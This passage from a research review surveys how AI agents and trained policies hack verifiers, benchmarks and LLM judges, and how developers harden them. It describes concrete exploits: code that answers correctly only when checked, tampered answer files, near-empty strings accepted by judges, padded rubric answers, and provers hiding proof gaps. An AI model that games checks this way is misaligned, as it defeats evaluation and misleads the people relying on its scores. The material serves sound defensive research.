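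Isolation accounts for most of the fall in known exploits. When the researchers ran the loop on Terminal-Bench without isolation, these exploits still succeeded in 82% of attempts. This supports the view that the shared container was a large part of the problem in June, although the two studies used different models and gave the hints differently.

When the attacker could read the verifier, isolation alone did little, and repeated repairs helped more. On Terminal-Bench, Opus 5's attack success rate fell from 96% to 77% after two rounds of repair, 67% after ten and 63% after fifteen. A single repair based on up to 15 earlier attacks, with the same checks on the patch, reduced it only to 83%.

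One KernelBench task shows why it helps to attack a verifier again after each repair. The hacker first tampered with the stored answers. After the fixer protected those, the hacker wrote a program that calculated correctly when the verifier checked its output but returned zeros when the verifier timed it. The fixer extended the checks to the timed runs. Every timed run used the same input, so the hacker's next program stored its first correct answer and returned it each time. The fixer then supplied a new input for each run, and the next three attacks failed.

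The method is cheap. Zeng and colleagues estimate model costs of $1.45 per task on Terminal-Bench and $4.42 on KernelBench, excluding some of the judging and reviewing. The method worked less well on 155 tasks from SETA, a large, automatically generated collection, where Opus 5's success rate in fresh attacks fell from 90% to 35%.

### Flaws in a benchmark's design

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, looked for flaws that affect a whole benchmark. Their system, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to map how the benchmark's evaluation works, search the code for eight recurring types of flaw, and then build an exploit that must run through the benchmark's official entry point. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal evaluation.

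In May 2026 the team reported 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench and two versions of SWE-bench. On nine of the ten, BenchJack's exploits earned nearly perfect scores without solving any tasks. Zhong and colleagues had found only 15% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 hackable, but their attackers worked on each task separately and couldn't read the evaluation code. BenchJack could read the code, and it needed only one flaw shared by all the tasks. The most damaging flaws were a lack of separation between agent and evaluator, and an evaluator that relied on reports from an environment the agent controlled.

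Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch each benchmark. The patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but when BenchJack attacked again, its success rate fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Those four already had good isolation and clear rules for reading an agent's output. With up to three rounds of patching, the share of hackable tasks on them fell below 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. The team chose these four because a first patch had worked well on them, so the result can't be generalised to the other six. BenchJack was also both the attacker during patching and the final test, whereas Zhong and colleagues tested their defences with different models.

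### Hardening against agents that nobody told to cheat

The attackers in all these experiments were told to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how hardening affects agents that are given a task without that instruction. Each task involves several steps, such as cleaning data and training a small model on it, and has both an honest solution and possible shortcuts. Thaman ran 13 models, using fixed rules to find exploits in their action logs and a separate program to check their answers by recalculating them.

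Hardening cut the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of successful runs fell only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The table shows the effect of each measure on its own.

| Measure | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random file names or codes that must carry through the steps | 5.2% |
| Checks that the agent carried out each step | 4.4% |
| No access to files the task doesn't need | 4.1% |
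| Isolated grader with protected files and strict rules for output | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The four separate reductions add up to more than 100%, so some of the defences must block the same exploits. The best single defence removed only about 40% of exploits, while the combination removed 88%. The defences gave the agents fewer opportunities to cheat, but these figures don't measure whether the agents became less willing to.

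Low exploit rates on easy tasks may not last on harder ones. Thaman made versions of the tasks that took more work to solve honestly but had the same shortcuts. The typical successful honest run went from 12 tool calls to 23, and exploit rates rose for all 13 models, including from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had taken no shortcuts on the standard versions, took one in 1.8% of runs, although that increase is too small to be conclusive on its own. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns unless evaluators keep updating it as models improve.

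### What a zero attack success rate proves

A rate of zero means only that particular attackers, with particular knowledge and a limited number of attempts, found nothing. In the June experiments, when the hacker could neither read the KernelBench verifier nor benefit from shared patches, it ran out of ideas in the second round, and the loop labelled the task robust. Claude Opus 4.7 then succeeded in 61% of its fresh attacks, the same rate as against the original verifier.

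The attacker's knowledge matters just as much. In October, Opus 5 had no success against the hardened KernelBench verifiers when it knew only the task, but succeeded in 81% of attempts when it could read their code. The hardened verifiers therefore still had weaknesses, and an agent would have the same advantage if the evaluation code were published or if it found a way to read it.

The number of attempts also limits the conclusion. If 49 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%. Zeng and colleagues report that 201 of the 295 tasks that Opus 5 could originally hack withstood all three fresh attacks after hardening. For any one of those 201 tasks, the true success rate could still be over 60%.

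This matters most in training. If an agent finds an exploit once in 1,000 attempts, a test of 49 attacks would miss it about 95% of the time, but a training run with 100,000 attempts would reward it about 100 times. Zhong and colleagues argue that a hacker from the same generation of models as the agent will tend to think of the same exploits. That is plausible for a single evaluation, but training can amplify behaviour that is rare in both models. Their test attackers also submitted each program without learning whether it had passed, while a model in training learns from every reward. Zeng and colleagues leave training on hardened tasks to future work.

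### The cost of a stricter verifier

On Terminal-Bench, the June loop lowered the pass rate of honest attempts from 76% to 65%, even though a solver had passed the verifier after each patch. One pass shows only that the verifier accepts one solution. In a task about repairing a statistical model, the fixer added a check that compared intermediate calculations with a reference. The check stopped agents from faking a successful result, but it also rejected sound repairs that changed the model's objective slightly. Some of the other newly rejected attempts may have been honest mistakes that the old tests missed, so the 11-point fall probably overstates the damage.

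The October checks reduced the number of honest solutions that failed because of hardening. With all three checks in place, Opus 5's honest pass rate on Terminal-Bench was 91%, compared with 93% before hardening. Without them, it fell to 71%, while the success rate of attackers who could read the verifier fell only from 63% to 58%. Removing the solver alone left the honest pass rate at about 91%, presumably because the review and the replayed solutions caught most of the same faults. The solver still caught some that they missed. For example, all 11 replayed solutions passed after one patch, but the patch had left a file off the list to copy, and a new honest solution needed that file.

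False negatives can do lasting harm if a hardened verifier supplies the reward in training. The over-strict KernelBench verifier rejected a whole way of writing GPU programs, the one that the instructions recommend. A model trained with this verifier would probably have learned to avoid that approach, much as one of the models trained by Egashira and colleagues stopped answering in English.

Benchmarks can reject sound work even when their verifiers haven't been hardened. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which was also too easy to cheat. The defects included instructions that contradicted the tests and software that had changed since the benchmark's release. Version 2.1 (2026) fixed them. Across 19 agents, scores rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking hardly changed.

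Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has kept the agent and the verifier in separate containers and saved the agent's output. Under the version rules introduced with 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team must regrade the saved output after blocking an exploit or loosening an over-strict test, but does not have to rerun the agents. Mistakes in a training reward are harder to correct, because the model has already learned from them.

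## Language models that grade answers against a rubric

The verifiers in Terminal-Bench check an agent's work by running tests. No program can test whether a reply to a worried patient is accurate, complete and clear. Doctors could not read everything a model writes during training either, since one medical run described below produced about a million answers. Developers therefore use an LLM judge, a language model asked to accept, reject or score another model's output.

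Judges are also useful in mathematics, because fixed rules reject many correct answers. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that common rule-based checkers recognised only about 86% of correct answers.

### From a rubric to a reward

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria. The judge decides whether an answer meets each one, and a formula turns these verdicts into a score. If the judge gives only an overall mark, developers can't tell which qualities earn a high mark.

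Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The table shows a possible rubric, in which the negative weight marks something the answer should avoid. The verdicts are for an answer that explains the risk of bleeding but doesn't mention a doctor or pharmacist.

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding, and explains why | 5 | Yes | 5 |
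| Suggests asking a doctor or pharmacist | 3 | No | 0 |
| Recommends a dose of ibuprofen | −2 | No | 2 |

The reward is the points earned divided by the sum of the weights, ignoring minus signs, so this answer gets 7/10, or 0.7. If the judge wrongly credited the second criterion, the reward would rise to 1. An empty answer would earn 0.2 for not recommending a dose.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) use this formula to study what happens when a model trains against such a reward. Every weight in their training data was positive, and prohibitions were worded as statements such as "the answer contains no medically incorrect statements".

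### A weak judge and a strong one

The researchers, who work at the data company Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in four runs, two on medical questions and two on science questions. In each field, the two runs differed only in the judge that supplied the rewards, which was either a weak one, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded the answers, but the researchers did not use its grades for training.

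On answers from the untrained model, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both fields. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. The 83% overstates how reliable its acceptances were, because the untrained model met only about a quarter of the medical criteria by weight. Wrong acceptances made up 10% of all GPT-4o-mini's medical verdicts, which implies that it was wrong about roughly a third of the criteria it credited, even before training began.

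Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues listed the criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited at the previous check. They defined the exploitation rate as the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the new credits have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the only one that all three members reject is the one with a weight of 5, the rate is 50%.

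| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel found that the policy's answers did not meet about two-thirds of the criteria for which it was newly rewarded. This share rose in the same way in medicine for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, although the panel gave their answers higher scores overall.

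The exploitation rate is a share, so it can also rise when genuine improvement slows. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. Some of the increase in the exploitation rate therefore probably reflects fewer real gains late in training.

A reversal also appeared on an outside benchmark, HealthBench, which tests medical conversations against rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1 did the grading. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The researchers say it lost 25% of its gain, but the scores they list imply about 19%. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at the end.

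### Three recurring mistakes

The judge wrongly gave credit 53,447 times across the four runs. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each mistake in one sentence, then grouped the explanations into three types of similar size. The warfarin question can illustrate all three.

In 36% of cases, the judges gave full credit for meeting only part of a criterion. For example, an answer might warn about bleeding without explaining why it happens. The judges had explicit instructions to reject a criterion unless the answer met every part of it, so the mistake wasn't due to an unclear rule.

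In 35% of cases, the judge gave credit for something the answer didn't say. For example, if the answer only advised people on blood thinners to be careful with painkillers, the judge might infer the warning about bleeding. In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted a loose match, such as a warning that ibuprofen can upset the stomach.

The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of different kinds of mistake were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The researchers conclude that the mistakes occur because rubrics are hard to check, not because of weaknesses specific to one model. However, a single model described all the mistakes, and the way it described them may have made the two judges look more alike than they were.

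### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Running three frontier judges throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a sign in the policy's own probabilities that it had stopped improving. They call their measure the self-internalization gap, and calculate it in three steps:

1. They add the rubric to the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions.
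2. They calculate how probable the policy finds each of these answers, first with the rubric in its instructions and then without it. Both figures are average log-probabilities per token, where a token is a word or part of a word.
3. They subtract the figure with the rubric from the figure without it, and average the result over all the answers.

If the average log-probability is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

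Answers written with access to the rubric are hard to match. The panel gave the untrained model's answers 0.75 when the model could read the medical rubrics. The policy trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38 without access to the rubrics.

In all four runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak judge's reward kept rising until the end of training or very near it, so it never indicated that training should stop. In the medical runs with the weak judge, the gap and the panel's score peaked at the same checkpoint for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies, but for the 32-billion-parameter policy the gap peaked 75 steps before the panel's score.

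This is promising, but the researchers ran each configuration only once. The measure also uses the rubric as its target, so it can't reveal anything the rubric leaves out.

### Higher scores for worse answers

The rubrics left out a good deal. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to 500 medical questions from the untrained model and the model trained under the strong judge. The three frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they graded without it. The table gives their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

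| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The problem is a specification gap, so a more accurate judge would not have prevented it. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. It is easy to list what a good answer should mention, but much harder to list every way an answer could be misleading or bloated.

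The policy improved on the presence criteria, which carried most of the weight. It met 42.5% of them, up from 27.6%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest rise was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers also became nearly three times as long, similar to how the Qwen Team's static web-page judges had encouraged ever longer code.

Longer answers also contained more false claims. As answers to a given question met more presence criteria, they tended to contain more claims and more errors, but the proportion of claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to the number of criteria met. This suggests that the additional errors came mainly from making more claims. These are correlations, and the researchers did not test the explanation by training a model on rubrics with a different balance.

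HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on errors and unwanted content. The overall rating without the rubric fell by only 0.24 points on HealthBench questions, which fits the explanation. It still fell while the model's HealthBench score rose by almost half, so an outside benchmark can share the training rubric's weakness.

Training with the strong judge still reduced overall quality less than training with the weak one. The drop was less than half as large in medicine and about a fifth as large in science.

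### How far to trust the reference panel

The graders without the rubric still had detailed instructions. They had to rate accuracy, conciseness and relevance before giving an overall score, and to count false claims. They also had to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This is reasonable for medical answers, but it probably widened the untrained model's lead.

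All the graders were language models, which often make correlated errors. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. They measured agreement using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for passes and fails. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored just over 80 in both fields, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

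By this standard the strong judge was as good as the panel used to check it, so some of the 15% to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected may have been correct. The much larger difference between the weak and strong judges is harder to attribute to errors by the panel, because the experts' labels also favour the strong judge. However, the experts graded answers from older models, and the study reports no human comparison of the trained and untrained models' answers.

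A policy can also learn to fool a reference judge it never trained against. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which policies trained with reasoning judges did this. The policies' answers also won 89.6% of comparisons in the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses an LLM judge.

### Judges that accept answers with no content

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the policy, unlike the medical one, did not have to write anything relevant. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, saw each question, the correct answer and the policy's response, and decided whether the response matched the answer. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and many only announced a solution without giving one, but the judge kept accepting them.

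The researchers then tested other judges with ten near-empty responses, including a blank space, single punctuation marks and stock opening phrases. The questions came from five collections, three of them mathematical. The table shows how often the judges accepted these responses.

| Judge | Average | Highest for one response and collection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
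| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

These judges were current in mid-2025, so the rates don't describe the best models of late 2026. But they show that a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to its worst cases. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, agreed closely with people on ordinary answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance).

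Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five verdicts was not a reliable defence. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the rate for the 7-billion-parameter version from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Hiding the question from the judge worked better. When Qwen2.5-72B was given only the response and the correct answer, its acceptance rate on grade-school maths problems fell from 87.6% to zero, possibly because a judge that sees the question may solve it, find that its own solution matches the correct answer, and credit the response for the match. On a collection of open-domain questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. The judge also often needs to see those questions to interpret the answers.

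### Generative and discriminative verifiers

Huang and colleagues found a similar failure after trying to improve a judge. They used a small reasoning model to recheck answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, and trained a policy on the combined verdicts. The policy's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks reached 58.3%, compared with 55.1% with the rule-based checker alone.

They then fine-tuned the small model on examples of good verification. On a fixed set of answers, it became better at recognising correct ones and wrongly accepted fewer answers for each one it rightly accepted. When it was used as the judge in training, however, its rewards began to diverge from GPT-4o's verdicts after about 450 steps. The policy had learned to produce a single bracket or a long string of nonsense, which the new judge accepted. The policy had not exploited the original, less accurate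 judge in this way.

The researchers tested each verifier with 13 types of deceptive answer. A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, while a discriminative one gives only the verdict. One generative verifier accepted 77.9% of the answers that merely stated that they were correct and that the steps had been checked. Neither of the two discriminative verifiers accepted more than 1.1% of the answers of any type for which the main results give figures. Gupta and Joshi report that a discriminative verifier also withstood training against it.

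Written reasoning may give a deceptive answer more chances to influence the verdict. But both discriminative verifiers came from one project, which trained them on about 190,000 examples of verification, so their training may matter more than their format. Zhao and colleagues' results also suggest this, because the general-purpose judges in their main test gave verdicts without step-by-step reasoning too, and some still accepted most of the empty responses.

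### An agent that overwhelmed its judge

Developers can rely less on a judge by checking whatever they can with fixed rules. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, does this for agents that use simulated phone apps, for example to update contacts or arrange a meeting. Its verifier compares every action that changes something with a reference list of required actions. Rules check exact details, such as which email the agent replied to, and the order and timing of actions. An LLM judge checks only text that can vary, such as the wording of a message.

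In a test on 450 attempts that people had labelled, 99% of the attempts the combined verifier accepted were correct, compared with 53% of those accepted by a judge that received all the criteria at once and decided alone.

When Froger and colleagues used an early version of the verifier as a training reward, an agent found a weakness in it. In search tasks, the only action to check is the final message to the user, so the outcome depended almost entirely on the judge. The agent learned to fill this message with increasingly complicated code that contained no answer, and the judge accepted it. Adding a general check on message style stopped the exploit, and the researchers saw no further reward hacking in follow-up experiments.

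### Which biases a policy finds

In these cases, researchers discovered the judge's weakness only after a policy had exploited it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted the weakness. One judge scored each answer against the rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature: particular words, a certain format, phrases of blessing, or praise of the answer itself. The policy, Qwen3-4B, was trained only on the combined reward, but the researchers recorded the two parts separately.

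Each feature was tested with instruction-following tasks and with HealthBench questions. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. In those six, the combined reward kept rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell. Training without a bonus raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

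The timing depended on whether the feature was already associated with good answers. Wang and colleagues used the first 60 steps to calculate an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful answers than in others. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 301 in the four runs with ratios of 0.86 or more, and at steps 460 and 478 in the two with ratios below 0.6. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is consistent with Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, in which a trigger's effect depended partly on whether it tended to accompany correct answers.

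The two features that the policy never exploited were phrases of blessing in the instruction-following tasks and the special format on HealthBench. The researchers suggest that both were too rare for the policy to discover in the time available. In a longer run, the policy might therefore discover a bias that it would miss in a shorter one.

Developers may be able to notice such changes without knowing the bias in advance. Wang and colleagues built an auditing agent that reads only the questions, answers and scores in the training log. According to Gupta and Joshi, it flagged all six runs in which the policy exploited the bonus.

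### Retraining judges on the failures

Once developers know which answers a judge wrongly accepts, they can train it to reject them. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it as wrong. These sentences mostly restated the task, for example by saying that the next step was to find an average. The researchers added them to 160,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned two Qwen models on the combined set.

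The smaller of the two retrained judges accepted the ten near-empty responses only 0.1% of the time on average, although none of the ten had appeared in the added examples. It was no harsher on genuine answers, and its kappa with human graders was 0.90. However, the researchers tested the judges only on fixed responses and did not train a policy against them.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that included training, in which Li, Wu and Liu searched for short strings that flipped a judge's verdict from no to yes, and retrained the judge to reject them. Over ten training runs, the average number of wrong acceptances fell from 655 to 42. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, so a few very bad runs account for much of the original average. Retraining also prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two sets of problems. Most of these collapses involved empty answers.

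Li, Wu and Liu searched again and found new strings that retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Some of these figures come from judges other than the one used in the training runs, so they can't show how close those runs came to failing.

The remaining errors also matter more when the task is harder. If a policy already solves 60% of its problems, a meaningless string that passes 31% of the time earns less reward than an honest attempt, so training should favour honest attempts. For a policy that solves only 5%, the string earns about six times as much reward as trying.

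## A trained verifier for mathematical proofs

When Li, Wu and Liu retrained judges to reject deceptive strings, a new search found other strings that still passed. Developers can instead run the search throughout training, so that one model produces wrong answers that the verifier accepts while the verifier learns to reject them. Several experiments of this kind use mathematics, where graders usually agree on whether a step is wrong once someone points it out.

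### Provers that try to mislead

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed a game between a powerful but untrusted model, the prover, and a weaker one, the verifier. The verifier earns a reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover sends it a message and earns a reward whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if the correct answer is "no". In one task, the question was whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the location of the plus sign, and the verifier learned to check that location. When there was no plus sign, the prover sent the location of the most similar patch, and the verifier rejected it. Verifiers trained only with cooperative provers were easy to deceive.

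The game works only if the verifier commits to its strategy before the prover does, or at the same time. A prover that has to commit first does best by sending no useful information, because the verifier would use any it received to identify the cases where the answer is "no". If the verifier commits first, without knowing which question it will face, its best strategy ensures that the right evidence can always convince it of a true "yes" (completeness) and that no message can convince it of a false one (soundness), so it has no false positives.

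*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) applied the idea to grade-school maths problems with known answers. One language model played both a helpful prover and a "sneaky" one, depending on its instructions. The helpful prover was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier scored as convincing, and the sneaky prover for solutions with wrong answers that the verifier scored as convincing. The verifier was much smaller, with about a thousandth of the prover's training compute in the main runs. In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from earlier provers, then trained the provers against it.

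Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier accepted, and its mistakes became subtler. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people working under a strict time limit became better at judging its solutions. By contrast, a model trained only to reach the right answer eventually wrote largely unintelligible solutions.

Making the verifier larger helped only up to a point. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood every test attack after the first round, but one as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, although they could not rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

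The solutions were easier to check but less often right. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60%, against 80% for the model trained only on correctness. They avoided most of this loss of accuracy by training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. In their own test with small models, accuracy was 57.0% for the solver, 56.9% for the rewritten solutions and 22.3% for a single prover that did both jobs. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

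### A right answer from a wrong argument

In these experiments, a solution counted as correct if its final answer was correct. But a faulty method can still produce a correct answer. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but the same method would wrongly turn 13/34 into 1/4. Many problems in higher mathematics also have no final answer to check, because the task is to prove a given statement.

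The Chinese company DeepSeek addressed this with a model it released in November 2025. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes training the model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and to check them without a reference solution. Models trained on final answers were a poor starting point because they often accepted proofs with obvious flaws.

The team collected 17,503 competition problems and had an earlier model write proofs for them. Mathematical experts then scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, a generally sound one with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and one with a fatal error or gap 0. The verifier learned by reinforcement learning to write an analysis of each proof, listing any problems, and to end with a score. Its reward was:

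reward = format × (1 − |predicted score − expert score|)

The format term is 1 if the response follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. A verifier that predicts 0.5 for a proof with an expert score of 0 gets 0.5, and one that predicts 1 gets 0.

This formula doesn't take into account the problems that the verifier lists. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that might be zero, and the experts give it 0.5. A verifier that misses this error and lists a valid use of induction as a problem still receives the full reward if it predicts 0.5. Someone who revised the proof based on that feedback would change the valid step and leave the error in place.

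Verifiers can also exploit their rewards in cruder ways. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier on critiques of solutions to maths problems. Because most of the solutions were wrong, the verifier learned to reject everything, and the researchers had to balance the numbers of right and wrong solutions.

### Checking the verifier's objections

To discourage invented flaws, Shao and colleagues added a second verifier, called a meta-verifier. Experts rated the first verifier's analyses by whether the reported problems existed and justified the score, and the meta-verifier learned to predict these ratings. The team then multiplied the first verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. In the example, the false objection to induction would get a rating of 0, which would reduce the whole reward to 0.

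On proofs kept aside for validation, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its accuracy at predicting the experts' scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier supplied both these ratings and part of the training reward, so the rise is a gain in a proxy reward. Some of it may come from analyses that the meta-verifier rates more highly but that are no better.

The meta-verifier also does not check for errors that an analysis misses. Under its instructions, an analysis that reports no problems counts as reasonable even if the proof contains an obvious mistake. Only the comparison with the expert score penalises a missed error. The extra check is therefore a reason to trust the verifier's objections more, but not its approval.

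### Rewarding a model for admitting errors

The team next trained a generator to write proofs, using the verifier's score as the reward. When the generator had to assess its own proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded the self-assessment too:

reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score)

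The verifier provides the proof score. The assessment score is the product of a meta-verification rating and 1 minus the distance between the generator's score for its own proof and the verifier's score. The table applies the formula to five cases, assuming the right format and a full meta-verification rating. An assessment that hides an error can receive a full rating because the rules disregard missed errors.

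| Proof and self-assessment | Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete proof, described as complete | 1 | 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1.00 |
| Minor gap, admitted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
| Minor gap, hidden | 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 |
| Fatal error, admitted | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| Fatal error, hidden | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator's reward is 0.12 higher if it admits the minor gap than if it hides it, and a further 0.38 higher if it repairs the gap. The reward therefore encourages the generator to look for errors in its draft and fix them before it finishes.

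This incentive depends on the verifier detecting the gap. If the verifier misses it and gives the proof a score of 1, a generator that hides the gap gets a reward of 1.00, while one that admits it gets 0.76 + 0.12 = 0.88. Admitting the gap then lowers the reward by 0.12, the same amount by which it raises the reward when the verifier detects the gap. On average, admitting an error gives a higher reward than hiding it only if the verifier catches errors of that kind more than half the time. The same threshold applies to fatal errors.

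Yang and colleagues measure honesty differently, by letting the system decline to answer. A correct answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0, so answering raises the expected score only if the system is more likely to be right than wrong. Their verifier writes 16 critiques of each solution, and the system declines if the verifier approves the chosen answer in too few of them.

### Labelling new proofs without people

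As the generator improves, its errors become harder to find and experts take longer to label its proofs. Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with repeated checks:

1. The verifier analyses each proof several times independently.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a problem, several meta-verifications decide by majority whether the problem is real.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score hold up, the proof receives that score. If no analysis has found a real problem, it receives 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

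In the last two rounds of training, this procedure supplied all the new labels. The team says the labels agreed well with expert judgement but gives no figures. The main risk is that every analysis misses an error, so the procedure labels a flawed proof as correct and the next verifier learns from that label.

### Surviving 64 checks

For the hardest problems, the finished model searched for a proof by repeated revision. It began with 64 proofs of each problem and analysed each proof 64 times. In each round, it took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of its analyses, preferably ones that reported problems, and wrote a revised proof for each of the 512 pairs. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 of its analyses, or after 16 rounds.

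Mathematical experts graded the highest-scoring proofs from three competitions.

| Competition | Result |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit for another |
| Putnam 2024, for undergraduates | 11 of 12 solved, 118 of 120 points |

The best human score on that Putnam paper was 90. Experts also graded the model's proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. On the easier half, the model beat the Google DeepMind system that had reached gold-medal standard at the IMO, and on the harder half it came close.

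Other results in *DeepSeekMath-V2* rest on the system's own verifier, which makes them much weaker evidence. On 91 unpublished problems, the verifier rated the model's proofs above those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also gave higher scores to proofs of 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist as the model revised them. But DeepSeek's generator, unlike the other two models, was trained to score well with this verifier, and revisions guided by a model's own objections will tend to score higher with a verifier that applies the same standards.

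### Rejecting a proof on one objection

If a search requires a proof to pass all 64 checks, a single failed check blocks it. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, studied this rule separately from any particular generator. In their tests, strong and weak models accepted correct proofs at similar rates but differed widely in how many flawed ones they caught. Majority voting hardly helped, because it accepts a flawed proof when most checks miss the error, whereas the strict rule rejects the proof if even one check finds it.

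The best version first checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. On 1,000 human-graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, this method raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini caught from about 66% to 82%, but the share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 92% to 85%.

The researchers then read a sample of these apparent false rejections. Of the 20 from GPT-5, nine pointed to serious errors that the human graders had missed, nine pointed to minor errors, and two were baseless. Of the 20 from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller model, 18 were baseless. A strict rule therefore suits a verifier that rarely invents objections.

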